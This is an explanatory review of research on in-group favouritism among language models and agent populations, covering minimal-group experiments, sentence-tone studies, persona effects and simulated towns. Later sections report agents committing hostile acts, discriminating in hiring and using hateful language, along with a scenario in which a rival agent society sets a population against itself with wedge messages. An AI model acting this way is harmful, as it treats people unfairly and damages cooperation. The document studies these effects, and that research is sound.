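# In-Group Favouritism and Us-Versus-Them Behaviour Among Language-Model Agents

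## Groups, favouritism and wedge messages: the ideas behind the experiments

In-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better than members of other groups. Social psychologists have studied it in people for more than half a century, and since 2023 researchers have looked for it in language models, which produce text by continuing the text they receive. This matters in practice because developers have begun to run these models in groups, where they exchange messages, divide up work and keep records of who did what. If such a group can split into "us" and "them", an outsider might be able to cause the split. The experiments on models borrow most of their methods and vocabulary from research on people.

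### What an agent is, and how it comes to have a group

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. In each round, the program assembles a prompt (the text the model will continue) from the agent's role, a summary of past events and the available actions. The model's reply names one action, and the program carries it out, updates its records and starts the next round. The model keeps nothing between rounds, so the program stores the agent's memory as text and includes it in later prompts. An agent population is a large group of these agents that interact over time.

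*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) is a clear example of the design. Twenty agents interact over 500 turns. On each turn, one agent is paired with a random peer and picks one of six actions, including a compliment, an offer of alliance, criticism and gossip. Each agent has a short personality description, a memory summary that the program updates every 20 turns, and a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent. The scores start at 0.5 and change by fixed rules; for example, cooperation adds 0.20 and criticism subtracts 0.15. Because the prompt includes the current scores, how agents treat each other early on can affect how they treat each other later.

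Psychologists call a group minimal when its members share an arbitrary label but no past or interests. Lee's program creates two such groups by labelling half of the agents "Kappa" and the other half "Tilon", two meaningless names assigned only by position in a list. In some runs, the prompt includes the agent's own label and that of the peer it faces; in others, it omits the peer's label.

### Tajfel's minimal-group experiments

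The minimal group paradigm comes from Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, who first described it in 1970 in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, an article for Scientific American. According to *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact* (Otten, 2016), Tajfel and his collaborators planned to start with a situation so simple that nobody would discriminate, then add features until people did. Participants discriminated even in the starting situation, so the researchers never added any.

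*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Participants aged 14 and 15 estimated how many dots had appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each participant in private that their answers placed them in a particular group, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group, but had in fact assigned the groups at random. Next, the participants awarded money to pairs of other participants, never to themselves. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, stress that they knew only each recipient's code number and group, and that the groups did not meet and had no earlier quarrel.

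The awards took the form of a choice from a matrix, with one row of amounts for each recipient and usually thirteen columns. The participant picked a column, and each recipient got the amount in it. Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, prints a well-known version. Four of its columns show how it works:

| Column | Insider receives | Outsider receives | Insider's lead | Total paid |
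|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | +6 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | +3 | 17 |
| 7 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 13 | 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |

Somebody who wants the most for their own group should pick column 13, where the insider gets 19, and so should somebody who wants to get as much money as possible from the experimenter. Column 7 is the fair choice. The only obvious reason to pick column 1 is to see the insider get more than the outsider, and it gives the insider twelve points fewer than column 13.

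Tajfel, Billig and colleagues reported in 1971 that seeking the largest joint payoff had no significant effect on how participants divided real money. Seeking the largest profit for their own group did have an effect, but the clearest effect came from trying to make the gap between the groups as wide as possible, even at the expense of other advantages. A wish to benefit their own group would not by itself explain that behaviour.

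To measure the motive, researchers also present the matrix with the rows swapped, so that the insider's amounts run from 1 to 25 and the outsider's from 7 to 19. The last column now has the largest amount for the insider, the largest lead and the largest total. Suppose a participant goes 10 of the 12 steps towards that column. In the original matrix, where lead and total conflict, the same participant chooses column 4, which is 3 steps towards the largest total and 9 steps towards the largest lead. Blank calculates the "pull" of the lead as 10 − 3 = 7. The pull of the total is 10 − 9 = 1, so this participant cares much more about the insider's lead than about the total.

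Averages of such scores can mislead. In Blank's experiment with 32 people, fairness was the dominant strategy for about half (15.5, since he split ties), while the widest gap in favour of the in-group was dominant for seven. Two people favoured the out-group. A modest average bias may therefore come from a slight bias in everyone or from a minority who favour their own group as much as the matrix allows. Random choices also average out to something that looks like fairness. Otten's review is a little more cautious than the 1971 summary. It reports that fairness strongly guided allocations and that the wish for a gap between the groups beat the wish for profit "in some instances".

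The basic finding that people favour their own minimal group has held up well. Billig and Tajfel obtained it in 1973 even when they told participants that the assignment was random, which rules out the idea that Klee admirers were simply rewarding people of similar taste. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 20-country study from 2025 that found favouritism in every country, to varying degrees.

The meaning of the finding is less settled. One old objection is that participants guessed what the experimenter wanted, since they may have assumed that groups were supposed to matter if their booklet mentioned them on every page. Tajfel and Turner answer that interviews after the sessions found no shared idea of the proper way to behave, and that only a tiny minority of participants had some notion of the hypothesis. They add that the objection doesn't explain why a mere hint produces competition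 so much more readily than fairness or joint profit. That is a reasonable answer for teenagers in 1971, but I think the objection is too strong to dismiss in the same way for language models, because their training text probably includes accounts of these experiments.

Another objection is that participants may favour their own group out of self-interest, because they expect its members to return the favour. Otten lists this among the paradigm's open criticisms. This objection matters for agents too, since many of them meet the same peers repeatedly.

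### Favouritism is not hostility

In a simpler measure than the matrix, an agent splits ten points between an insider and an outsider. If it gives the insider seven and the outsider three, its favouritism score is 7 − 3 = +4. An even split scores 0, and giving the insider three and the outsider seven scores −4, which means the agent favours the out-group.

Because the total stays at ten, every extra point for the insider is taken from the outsider, so +4 could reflect a wish to help the insider, to hold the outsider down or to be ahead. The decider also gives up nothing by favouring the insider. A stricter test gives the decider a stake, such as points it could have kept. Tajfel and Turner describe such an experiment, in which people divided money or points between themselves and one anonymous other, and kept relatively less when the other belonged to their own minimal group. In later work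 that Otten reviews, participants playing with Monopoly money gave most to themselves, but still favoured their own group with what remained.

Hostility means negative words or harmful acts directed at the out-group. Giving outsiders less than insiders is not hostile in this sense, because an outsider who receives three points is still better off than before. To detect hostility, an experiment must offer both a way to harm the outsider, such as a fine or an insult, and the option of leaving the outsider alone.

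The psychologist Marilynn Brewer made the distinction central to the study of prejudice. In *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999), she argued from laboratory and cross-cultural findings that attachment to one's own group is independent of negative attitudes to others, and that much discrimination comes from preferential treatment of insiders. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Hate Other Groups To Love Your Own* (2007) reports that she also rejects the belief that a group needs an enemy to hold together. Favouritism still harms outsiders, such as the person who doesn't get a job, but a population whose members merely prefer their own kind may never fight.

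Experiments with punishments give this view some support. Otten reports that bias in minimal groups is reliable mostly when people hand out good things, and unreliable when they hand out penalties or negative descriptions. But the evidence is mixed. Tajfel and colleagues found favouritism with both rewards and penalties in their first series of experiments. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis in which few studies confirmed the difference and others did not find it.

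### What turns a category into a conflict

Tajfel and Turner built social identity theory to explain why a meaningless category affects people's behaviour. People want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from how their groups compare with others. They therefore look for ways in which their own group comes out ahead, and in Tajfel's booklets money was the only way available. According to the theory, column 1 is appealing because it puts their own group ahead by seven to one, whereas 19 against 25 would leave it behind.

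The theory also requires that members see the group as part of who they are, that the situation allow a comparison, and that the other group be worth comparing with. The underlying motive is self-esteem, which nobody has shown a language model to have. An agent that favours its group may give the same results as a Bristol schoolchild for a different reason, for instance because text about groups usually shows favouritism.

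John Turner and colleagues added in 1987 that a category produces discrimination only when it is salient, meaning active in the current situation. A person can be a Catholic, a nurse and a Liverpool supporter at once, and the situation determines which of these affects her behaviour. In the meta-analysis that Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe, salience was the factor that most consistently increased bias between minimal groups. Reminders of loyalty or competition also increased the bias, while an emphasis on equality reduced it. With agents, an experimenter can control salience by including the group label in the prompt or leaving it out. A cue effect is favouritism that a visible label produces without any shared history, and a history effect is whatever a record of group members' past behaviour adds to it.

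Muzafer Sherif's realistic conflict theory holds that groups become hostile when they compete for something only one can have, and cooperate when they share a goal that neither can reach alone. Sherif tested this at boys' holiday camps, where the organisers set up contests that one side had to lose. Boys who had made friends in the first days of camp dropped those friendships once they were on opposing sides. Tajfel and Turner accept that such conflict is often sufficient for group-against-group behaviour, but the minimal-group results show that favouritism can appear without it. Tajfel and Turner also point out that conflicting interests don't always produce hostility. Groups at the bottom of a hierarchy have often accepted their position, and even looked up to those above them, as long as the hierarchy seemed legitimate.

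Gordon Allport's 1954 contact hypothesis holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the groups meet as equals, work towards common goals and have the support of authorities. A large meta-analysis by Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp in 2006 found that more contact is generally associated with less prejudice, even where Allport's conditions are only partly met. Sherif's camps suggest that contact is not always enough, because the boys had had plenty of friendly contact and their good relations still broke down during the contests.

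### Wedge messages

A wedge message is meant to set parts of a population against each other, whatever it says about the topic at hand. Unlike an ordinary persuader, its sender need not care which side wins. Even a true report of something an out-group member did can work very well as a wedge message.

The standard human example took place in Houston in May 2016. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes it in the second volume of its report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, published in 2019. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran social-media accounts under false American identities, controlled two Facebook pages, Heart of Texas and United Muslims of America. It used the first to call followers to a protest outside an Islamic centre against the spread of Islam in Texas, and the second to call followers to a rally in support of Islam at the same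 place and time. People turned up on both sides, and the agency had spent about $200 promoting the two events.

The agency made an existing division salient and gave each side an opponent across the street, without having to invent the groups or change anyone's mind about Islam.

The effect of such campaigns is much less clear. The Houston case shows that an outsider can bring opposing crowds together cheaply, but not how many of those people would have protested anyway, or whether they left more hostile than they arrived. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) followed about 1,200 American Twitter users in late 2017 and found no substantial change in political attitudes among those who interacted with the agency's accounts. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found that exposure on Twitter in 2016 was heavily concentrated among a small share of users, and found no meaningful relationship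 between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Both studies concern Twitter, whereas the Houston pages were on Facebook, and neither could rule out small effects or effects on a few people, who can be enough for a street confrontation.

In the agent version of this case, a population of agents takes the place of the Texans, and a rival society takes the place of the agency. The rival society is another agent population that has its own interests and can send messages to the first. The worry that it could use group bias to divide the first population depends on three claims.

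1. Agents favour their own group. A label has to change what they do, and the result is more convincing if favouring an insider costs them something.
2. The favouritism can become division or hostility. Agents might form factions, which are clusters that deal and agree mainly with their own side, or they might start to do harm. If Brewer is right about people, neither follows automatically from a preference for insiders.
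3. An outsider can bring this about by messages. The rival society can't rewrite the agents' prompts or hand out new labels, so its messages have to work on agents that already have instructions, memories and dealings with one another.

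## Favouritism in the sentences models write, 2023 to 2024

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of group favouritism in language models. The researchers gave each model the words "We are" or "They are" and measured the tone of the sentence it went on to write. The test used no agents, points to share out or arbitrary group labels. The preprint appeared in October 2023, and Nature Computational Science published the final version (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) in December 2024. It covers 77 models, from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to GPT-4 and some open models of early 2024. Developers have since replaced these models, so the numbers describe only older models, but later studies build on the method.

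### Completing "We are" and "They are"

The team collected at least 1,000 sentences of each kind from every model. They discarded very short sentences and any that shared a run of five words with another, which removed 40 to 70 per cent of the raw output. A smaller language model, a version of RoBERTa tuned to judge the tone of tweets, then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. One GPT-2 sentence that counted as positive described "us" as talented young people on their way up. A sentence from Meta's model OPT-IML that counted as negative called "them" a bunch of idiots, in coarser words.

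Hu and colleagues calculate two odds ratios for each model. The first, in-group solidarity, is the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive divided by the odds that a "They are" sentence is positive. The odds are the number of positive sentences divided by the number of all other sentences. If half of the "We are" sentences and a third of the "They are" sentences are positive, the odds are 1 and 0.5, and the ratio is 2. The second, out-group hostility, is the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative divided by the odds that a "We are" sentence is negative. A ratio of 1 means that the pronoun makes no difference to the tone.

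Long or repetitive sentences could distort the comparison, so they estimated the ratio with a logistic regression:

log-odds(positive) = α + β₁ · We + β₂ · variety + β₃ · length

Here "We" is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. "Variety" is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The solidarity ratio is e^β₁.

Across the 56 models that could continue the bare opening, the pooled odds ratios were 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility. All but four models showed solidarity, and all but six showed hostility. The published article gives these ratios as "93% more likely" and "115% more likely", which overstates the effects because odds are not probabilities. The pooled regression in the preprint still implies a clear gap. For sentences of average length in which nine words in ten are different, it implies that about 47% of "We are" sentences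 are positive, against 31% of "They are" sentences, and that about 11% of "We are" sentences are negative, against 21% of "They are" sentences. Almost four in five "They are" sentences are therefore neutral or positive.

| Source of the sentences | In-group solidarity | Out-group hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written web text, pooled | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 56 models with the bare opening, pooled | 1.93 | 2.15 |
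| GPT-2, smallest version | 2.53 | 2.34 |
| LLaMA 13B | 2.34 | 7.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.12 | 4.67 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The human figures come from sentences with the same two openings in four large collections of web text that developers use to train models. The team found no statistically significant difference from the human average in solidarity for 44 of the 56 models, and none in hostility for 42. Failing to find a difference in 2,000 sentences doesn't prove there is none, and the human figures reflect what people publish on the web, which may differ from what they feel about other groups. Still, most models seem to have roughly reproduced the slant of their training text. The LLaMA models are the clearest exceptions, with hostility ratios several times the human one. Larger models showed no more solidarity than smaller ones, and only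 very slightly more hostility.

The two openings also lead to different subjects. "We are" often begins a company's description of itself, which would be cheerful whatever the writer thought of outsiders. To control for this, Hu and colleagues sorted the sentences of 51 models into 60 topics and added topic to the regression. With topic included, 44 of the 51 models still showed solidarity, with an average ratio of about 2, and 37 still showed hostility, with an average of about 2.3. Hu and colleagues also tried GPT-2 with named groups, such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and got similar ratios.

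### Base models and chat models

A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually turn it into a chatbot through instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with good answers, and preference tuning, which adjusts it towards answers that people rate highly. The two models in the table above that went through this process show almost no favouritism. Most other tuned models also had ratios below 2, and several had no significant bias of at least one kind.

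The comparison is imperfect because the tuned models received a different prompt. A chatbot given only the words "We are" tends to reply that the message seems cut off, so Hu and colleagues gave these models a random sentence from the web as context and asked them to write a sentence with the required opening. A few models could handle both prompts, and for some of them the prompt changed the results greatly. The hostility ratio of Gemma-7B-IT, a tuned model from Google, fell from 8.66 with the bare opening to 1.27 with the longer prompt, while its solidarity ratio rose from 0.94 to 1.32.

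Comparisons within model families help separate the two explanations. In three families, the instruction-tuned versions showed less hostility than the base versions but no less solidarity. In several other families, the preference-tuned versions were lower on both measures, although the prompt had again changed along with the tuning. So tuning probably reduces the negative tone towards "them", but the evidence that it also reduces the extra warmth towards "us" is weaker.

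The results from real conversations were less reassuring than those from the test. The team extracted about 25,000 sentences with the two openings from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chats between people and models. The models' sentences had a solidarity ratio of 1.80 and a hostility ratio of 1.57, compared with 1.86 and 2.58 for the users' own sentences. In WildChat, which contains only chats with ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models' solidarity ratio was 1.71 and their hostility ratio 1.40, although GPT-4 had shown no gap in the test. The models may have been adapting to biased users, or the effect of tuning may weaken over a long exchange. People also ask chatbots to draft advertisements and complaints, which call for a positive or negative tone. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

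### Changing the training text

If models learn this bias from their training text, training them on different text should change it. Training a large model from scratch on text without group bias would have cost too much, so Hu and colleagues took twelve existing models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families and trained them further on tweets by US Republicans or Democrats. After this training, the solidarity ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 and the hostility ratio from 1.83 to 6.50.

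The rise in "solidarity" is misleading, though, because solidarity is a ratio between positive "We are" and "They are" sentences, and it rose only because the partisan models wrote fewer positive sentences about "them". According to a regression in the preprint that combines the models before and after this training, the odds of a positive "They are" sentence fell to 0.41 of their earlier value, while the odds of a positive "We are" sentence hardly moved (0.41 × 2.48 ≈ 1.02). The odds of a negative sentence doubled for "We are" and rose about sevenfold for "They are" (2.13 × 3.40 ≈ 7.2). Brewer's distinction between attachment to insiders and hostility to outsiders is therefore hard to apply to these ratios without also looking at how each kind of sentence changed.

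The team then tested which part of the partisan text was responsible. They picked out sentences with words such as "we" or "they", scored their tone with VADER, a program that rates text with a word list and a set of rules, and deleted some of them before training. They used the smallest GPT-2 and trained it in seven ways:

- on the full partisan text;
- on the text with half of the positive in-group sentences, half of the negative out-group sentences, or half of both;
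- on the text with none of the positive in-group sentences, none of the negative out-group sentences, or none of either.

Training on the full text raised both biases sharply, and the Republican tweets raised them more than the Democratic ones. Deleting half of the sentences made little difference. Deleting all the positive in-group sentences lowered the biases further and made the model's sentences about "us" more neutral. Deleting all the negative out-group sentences also lowered the biases, and the model's sentences about "them" became only slightly more negative, compared with much more negative after training on the full text. Deleting both kinds lowered the biases to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it, and solidarity almost disappeared.

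This is good evidence that training text can cause the bias, since changing the text changed the bias. In a commentary in the same journal, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, Savcisens (2025) also considers training data the likely source. But the experiment used a very small model and a late stage of training, and in none of the seven runs did the team delete an equal number of random sentences for comparison. The experiment also changed the model itself, which a rival society could not do by sending messages.

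### Giving a model a side

Developers often give an agent a persona, a character description in its prompt, which can include membership of a group. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such membership in *Persona Setting Pitfall*. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was either a Republican who believed in fewer government services and a free market, or a Democrat who believed in more services. They then asked it to rate its agreement with six Republican and six Democratic statements on a scale from −3 to +3, repeating each statement 100 times.

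| Average agreement | No identity | Republican | Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican statements | −1.53 | +0.90 | −2.54 |
| Democratic statements | +2.43 | −0.54 | +2.84 |

Dong and colleagues define in-group bias as the rise in agreement with the model's own side, and out-group bias as the fall in agreement with the other side. In-group bias was 2.43 and out-group bias was 2.97 for the Republican persona, compared with 0.41 and 1.02 for the Democratic persona. They conclude that out-group bias is at least as strong as in-group bias.

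The safer reading is that, once the limits of the scale are taken into account, each persona shifted GPT-4o toward its own party's statements about as much as against the other party's. Without an identity, GPT-4o already agreed with the Democratic statements at 2.43 out of a possible 3, so the Democratic persona could add at most 0.57. It covered about 72% of that distance, and about 69% of the distance available for rejecting Republican statements. The corresponding figures for the Republican persona were 54% and 55%.

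Whether this is bias at all is also debatable. One of the Democratic statements is that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime. A model that plays a Republican and disagrees has described a Republican opinion, perhaps accurately, without saying anything bad about Democrats. The persona prompts also spelled out part of the ideology. When the team used only the party label or only the description, the same pattern appeared but was much weaker.

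Their second experiment comes closer to measuring attitudes towards people. They used one sentence in the prompt to tell GPT-4o to suppose that it was a man or a woman, and asked about ten hostile generalisations, such as that women are too easily offended. As a "man", it rejected hostile statements about men more firmly (from −1.06 to −1.80) and those about women less firmly (from −2.58 to −2.08). As a "woman", it rejected the statements about men less firmly (−0.54), but also those about women slightly less firmly (−2.43), which is the opposite of favouring its own side. All these averages are below zero, so GPT-4o on the whole disagreed with hostile claims about both sexes, whatever its persona.

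### Chinese models and a look inside the network

Hu and colleagues tested only English. Liu, Li and colleagues extended the method to ten Chinese models, including versions of Qwen, ERNIE and DeepSeek, in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025; published in the 2026 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics). They collected 297,600 responses to general openings and to openings that named one of 240 social groups. Nearly all the models were biased in the same direction as the English ones, but the effect was often small, with many odds ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. Base models showed more negativity towards "them" than warmth towards "us", and instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in tone.

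They also measured toxicity with Perspective, an automatic service that scores from 0 to 1 how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. Toxicity differs from tone, since a condescending compliment about women can be positive and still offensive. After tuning, the toxicity gap between "us" and "them" persisted more than the gap in tone. A developer who checks only whether a model sounds friendly could therefore miss some of the remaining bias.

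Written Chinese made another test possible because it has two ways to write "they", one for groups in general and one for groups of women, which are pronounced the same. In several models, sentences with the feminine form were more toxic than those with the general form. Hu and colleagues' English prompts could not have revealed this difference, because English uses the same word for both.

If the bias were in one part of a model, a developer might be able to switch that part off. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (October 2026) tried this on four older base models: two sizes of GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They wrote 660 prompts of the form "Consider yourself liberals. We are so ...", with 165 identities, and measured whether the likely next words were happy or unhappy. When they let the models write 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), the text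 about "them" was less positive than the text about "us" in all four models. The average score for text about "them" was still above zero, which looks more like reduced warmth than hostility.

A language model passes information between many small components, and each connection between two components is called an edge. To find the edges that matter for the bias, Prama and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once as written and once with the identity replaced by the meaningless "abc". They then estimated, for each edge, how much the tone of the next word would change if only that edge carried its signal from the "abc" run. Few edges had a large estimated effect, and most of those were in the middle and later layers.

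Next, they replaced the signals on the top 1% of these edges, which reduced the bias score more than doing the same to an equal number of random edges. In Llama-3, the score fell by 35.6% with the targeted edges and 9.9% with the random ones. In the smallest GPT-2, it fell by only 3.2% and 1.6%.

The treatment badly damaged the models' general language ability. Llama-3's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, fell by 54%. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose by more than 100,000 on ordinary Wikipedia text. Llama-3's vocabulary has only about 128,000 tokens, so the treated model was not far from guessing at random. Prama and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop in bias may come from this damage. However, the random treatment raised perplexity even more and removed less bias, so the damage cannot explain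 the whole drop.

The edges for warmth towards "us" also differed partly from those for coldness towards "them". Among the 300 most important edges for each, 76% were shared in the smallest GPT-2 but only 33% in Llama-3. After Llama-2 was trained further on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts, only 2% of its most important in-group edges were still among the most important. A developer who found these edges in one version of a model might have to search again after the next update.

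### Sentences and acts

The models in these experiments never dealt with the people they wrote about. The "they" in "They are" usually refers to nobody in particular, and a model that finishes the sentence with an insult gains and loses nothing. GPT-4o with a Republican persona stated opinions but had no Democrat to help or harm. The title of Savcisens's commentary describes models as acting as if they belonged to a group, but the models only wrote text.

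A model's tone might not show how it would treat insiders and outsiders. A model that writes coldly about "them" might still divide ten points evenly between an insider and an outsider, while GPT-4, whose tone in the test was the same for both pronouns, might divide them unevenly. To test this, an experimenter has to ask the model to divide something between recipients.

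## Simulated communities that polarise or turn hostile, 2025

In 2025 researchers went beyond sentence completion and placed agents in simulated communities, where the agents could choose whom to interact with, argue, cooperate and attack. In one experiment the agents formed political camps, and in another, two groups with meaningless names turned hostile towards each other.

### Agents that sort themselves into camps

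In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated thousands of agents that built their own social network, discussed political issues and developed opinions. The agents clustered with others like themselves (homophily), and their opinions polarised. Piao and colleagues trace the result to mechanisms known from human networks, such as echo chambers, where people mostly hear views they already hold.

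Polarisation here means a pattern of opinions and contacts. Two agents can belong to opposing camps on taxation and still share work fairly. The result therefore shows that agents can form something like factions on their own, but not that these factions would harm each other.

Other simulations make it less clear that agents polarise on their own. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), a paper on opinion games, cites 2024 work by Chuang and colleagues in which networks of agents drifted towards consensus. The agents polarised only when the researchers induced confirmation bias, the tendency to trust whatever fits one's existing views. The paper also describes a 2025 simulation by Wang and colleagues, who fixed the network in advance and let a recommendation algorithm choose whom each agent heard.

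*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce and extend Wang's simulation. Agents saw neighbours with similar beliefs in one version, neighbours with distant or opposing beliefs in another, and neighbours chosen without regard to beliefs in a third. Agents that saw opposing beliefs ended up much less polarised than agents that saw similar ones.

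Whoever decides what agents see has a lot of influence over whether they polarise. A rival society that controlled the recommendation algorithm might split a population into camps without writing any messages. If it could only send messages, it would have to rely on the agents' own choice of contacts, and Piao's agents did tend to choose contacts similar to themselves.

### A town with two groups

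In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested directly for hostility, using a virtual town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Its 25 residents include shopkeepers, students and artists, each with a written personality and a memory. They plan their days, walk around, meet and talk, all in free text, and each step of the simulation covers ten seconds of simulated time.

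The researchers split the residents at random into groups of 12 and 13. They told each resident only which group it belonged to, such as Group A, and that there was also a Group B. They then varied realistic threats, which endanger people's safety or livelihood, and symbolic threats, which endanger their values or traditions.

Every resident received four statements about the other group, two for each kind of threat. In the realistic-threat condition, for example, a resident "strongly feels physically threatened" and economically threatened by the other group, but does not feel that it threatens his values or traditions. The program kept adding these statements to the resident's perceptions and memory, so they were in the prompt whenever he planned, acted or spoke. When the researchers asked residents to rate the threats from 1 to 7, the ratings stayed close to 7 throughout the three simulated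 days for the threats residents had been told they felt, and close to 1 for the others.

This design has no neutral baseline, because residents in the no-threat condition were told in their prompts that they did *not* feel threatened. The experiment therefore compares alarmed agents with reassured ones, and the difference is probably larger than it would be between alarmed agents and agents told nothing about the other group.

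The experiment had four conditions (neither threat, each one alone, or both), with ten runs of each. The 40 runs produced 527,387 actions, including 238,463 interactions between members of different groups. A second language model, Mistral Large, then judged whether an action towards the other group was hostile. Under its instructions, physical attacks, threats, harassment, trolling and discrimination all counted as hostile, so a nasty remark adds as much to the total as a physical attack.

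All the residents ran on Mistral Small 24B, an open model. Abdurahman and colleagues chose it because it has relatively few built-in restraints. In their preliminary tests, larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed all hostility or refused to produce it. The results therefore apply to a model that the researchers chose partly because it would produce hostile behaviour.

### How much more hostile the threatened agents were

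The main analysis is a regression that predicts each resident's rate of hostile acts in a given hour, meaning hostile acts as a share of everything the resident did. Leaving out the constant and the random differences between agents and runs, it is:

log(hostile rate) = 0.33 · realistic + 0.16 · symbolic − 0.15 · (realistic × symbolic) − 0.46 · earlier friendly contact + 0.04 · earlier hostility − 0.27 · time

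"Earlier" means the previous hour. The left-hand side is a logarithm, so adding 0.33 to it multiplies the hourly rate of hostile acts by e^0.33, or about 1.39, a 39% increase.

The full effect of a threat also depends on how the conditions enter the formula. If "absent" is 0 and "present" is 1, the coefficient is the whole effect. If "absent" is −1 and "present" is +1, going from one to the other is a step of two, and the effects are larger. This table gives the hostile rate under both codings, with the no-threat condition set to 1:

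| Condition | Coded 0 and 1 | Coded −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither threat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symbolic threat only | 1.17 | 1.86 |
| Realistic threat only | 1.39 | 2.61 |
| Both threats | 1.40 | 2.66 |

The second coding looks more likely because the standard errors of the two threats and their interaction are all 0.06. If the threats were coded 0 and 1, the interaction's standard error should be about 1.4 times as large as the others. Under either coding, a realistic threat increases hostility more than a symbolic one does, and the negative interaction means that the 0.16 increase from a symbolic threat almost disappears when a realistic threat is already present.

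These multiples apply to a low base rate. The constant in the town-wide regression implies roughly one hostile act per thousand actions, including eating and walking. The constant for a typical resident implies a far lower rate, about five per hundred thousand, which suggests that a few residents or a few runs account for most of the hostility. Across residents, the correlation between the realistic threat and the average rate of hostile acts was only 0.05.

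Hostility peaked early and then tended to fall, although the program kept supplying the threat statements. Earlier hostility predicted only slightly more hostility in the next hour. So no escalating feud developed in the town, at least within three days.

Friendly contact with the other group had the largest coefficient. Each additional unit in one hour was associated with about 37% fewer hostile acts in the next (e^−0.46 ≈ 0.63), which fits the contact hypothesis. Threatened residents had about as much friendly contact as reassured ones, so the result does not simply reflect frightened agents staying at home. But the researchers did not assign contact at random. A resident spending the morning peacefully in a mixed café may have had both more friendly contact and less reason to attack anyone.

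Three further sets of simulations gave the same ordering. In one, an early pilot with prompts that stressed the importance of the groups, realistic threat had an effect of only 0.11 and symbolic threat had an effect indistinguishable from zero. The researchers did not preregister the study or try different wordings of the threat statements, and all the sets used the same general framework. Their agreement makes it less likely that the ordering arose by chance, but it is little evidence that the ordering would hold with other models or prompts.

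### From favouritism to attacks

Brewer argued that people can prefer their own group without hating others, which raises the question of whether favouritism contributed to the attacks in the town. To measure favouritism without showing a resident the questions, the program copied the resident's current state and questioned the copy. The copy rated statements about whether members of its own group were, for example, more moral or more trustworthy than members of the other.

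Both threats increased this in-group bias, and here the symbolic threat had the larger coefficient (0.39, against 0.28 for the realistic threat). The correlations across residents were also much higher than for hostile acts, at 0.74 for the symbolic threat and 0.53 for the realistic one. Changing what these agents reported about the groups was evidently far easier than making them attack.

Abdurahman and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each threat's effect on hostility passed through in-group bias. One regression estimated how much the threat raised bias, and another estimated how much bias in one hour raised hostility in the next. The product of these two estimates is the indirect effect, and the rest of the threat's effect is the direct effect.

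| Threat | Effect through in-group bias | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.18) | 0.00 (−0.21 to 0.21) |
| Realistic | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.14) | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.37) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals. On these estimates, a threat to traditions led to attacks only by making agents think better of their own group relative to the other, while a threat to safety also led to attacks directly. Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that this bias fully mediates the effect of the threat to traditions. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval for the direct effect includes values twice as large as the indirect effect. They also manipulated the threat but not the bias, so something else that rises with bias might be causing the attacks.

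The result also does not refute Brewer. The questions were about whether insiders were *better than* outsiders, so a high score already includes a low opinion of the other group. Measuring attachment to the in-group alone would have been a fairer test.

The realistic threat strongly increased hateful language (0.98), and the symbolic threat increased it about half as much (0.46). But hateful conversation in one hour did not predict more hostile acts in the next, or more in-group bias. The researchers interpret hateful language as a symptom of feeling threatened. The classifier that detected it was not very accurate, scoring 0.61 out of 1 on its validation data, and errors of that size could hide a weak effect. Still, the result suggests that hateful talk between agents is not proof that attacks will follow.

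The team also tested hiring. Six residents who ran shops or held similar positions looked for staff, and they were less likely to decide in favour of candidates from the other group. Both kinds of threat widened the gap. The hiring bias fits Brewer's account, in which discrimination can occur without an attack.

### Majorities and separate neighbourhoods

In another 160 runs, Abdurahman and colleagues changed the layout of the town and the sizes of the groups without telling the residents. In some runs each group lived in its own part of town, and in some one group had 20 members and the other had 5.

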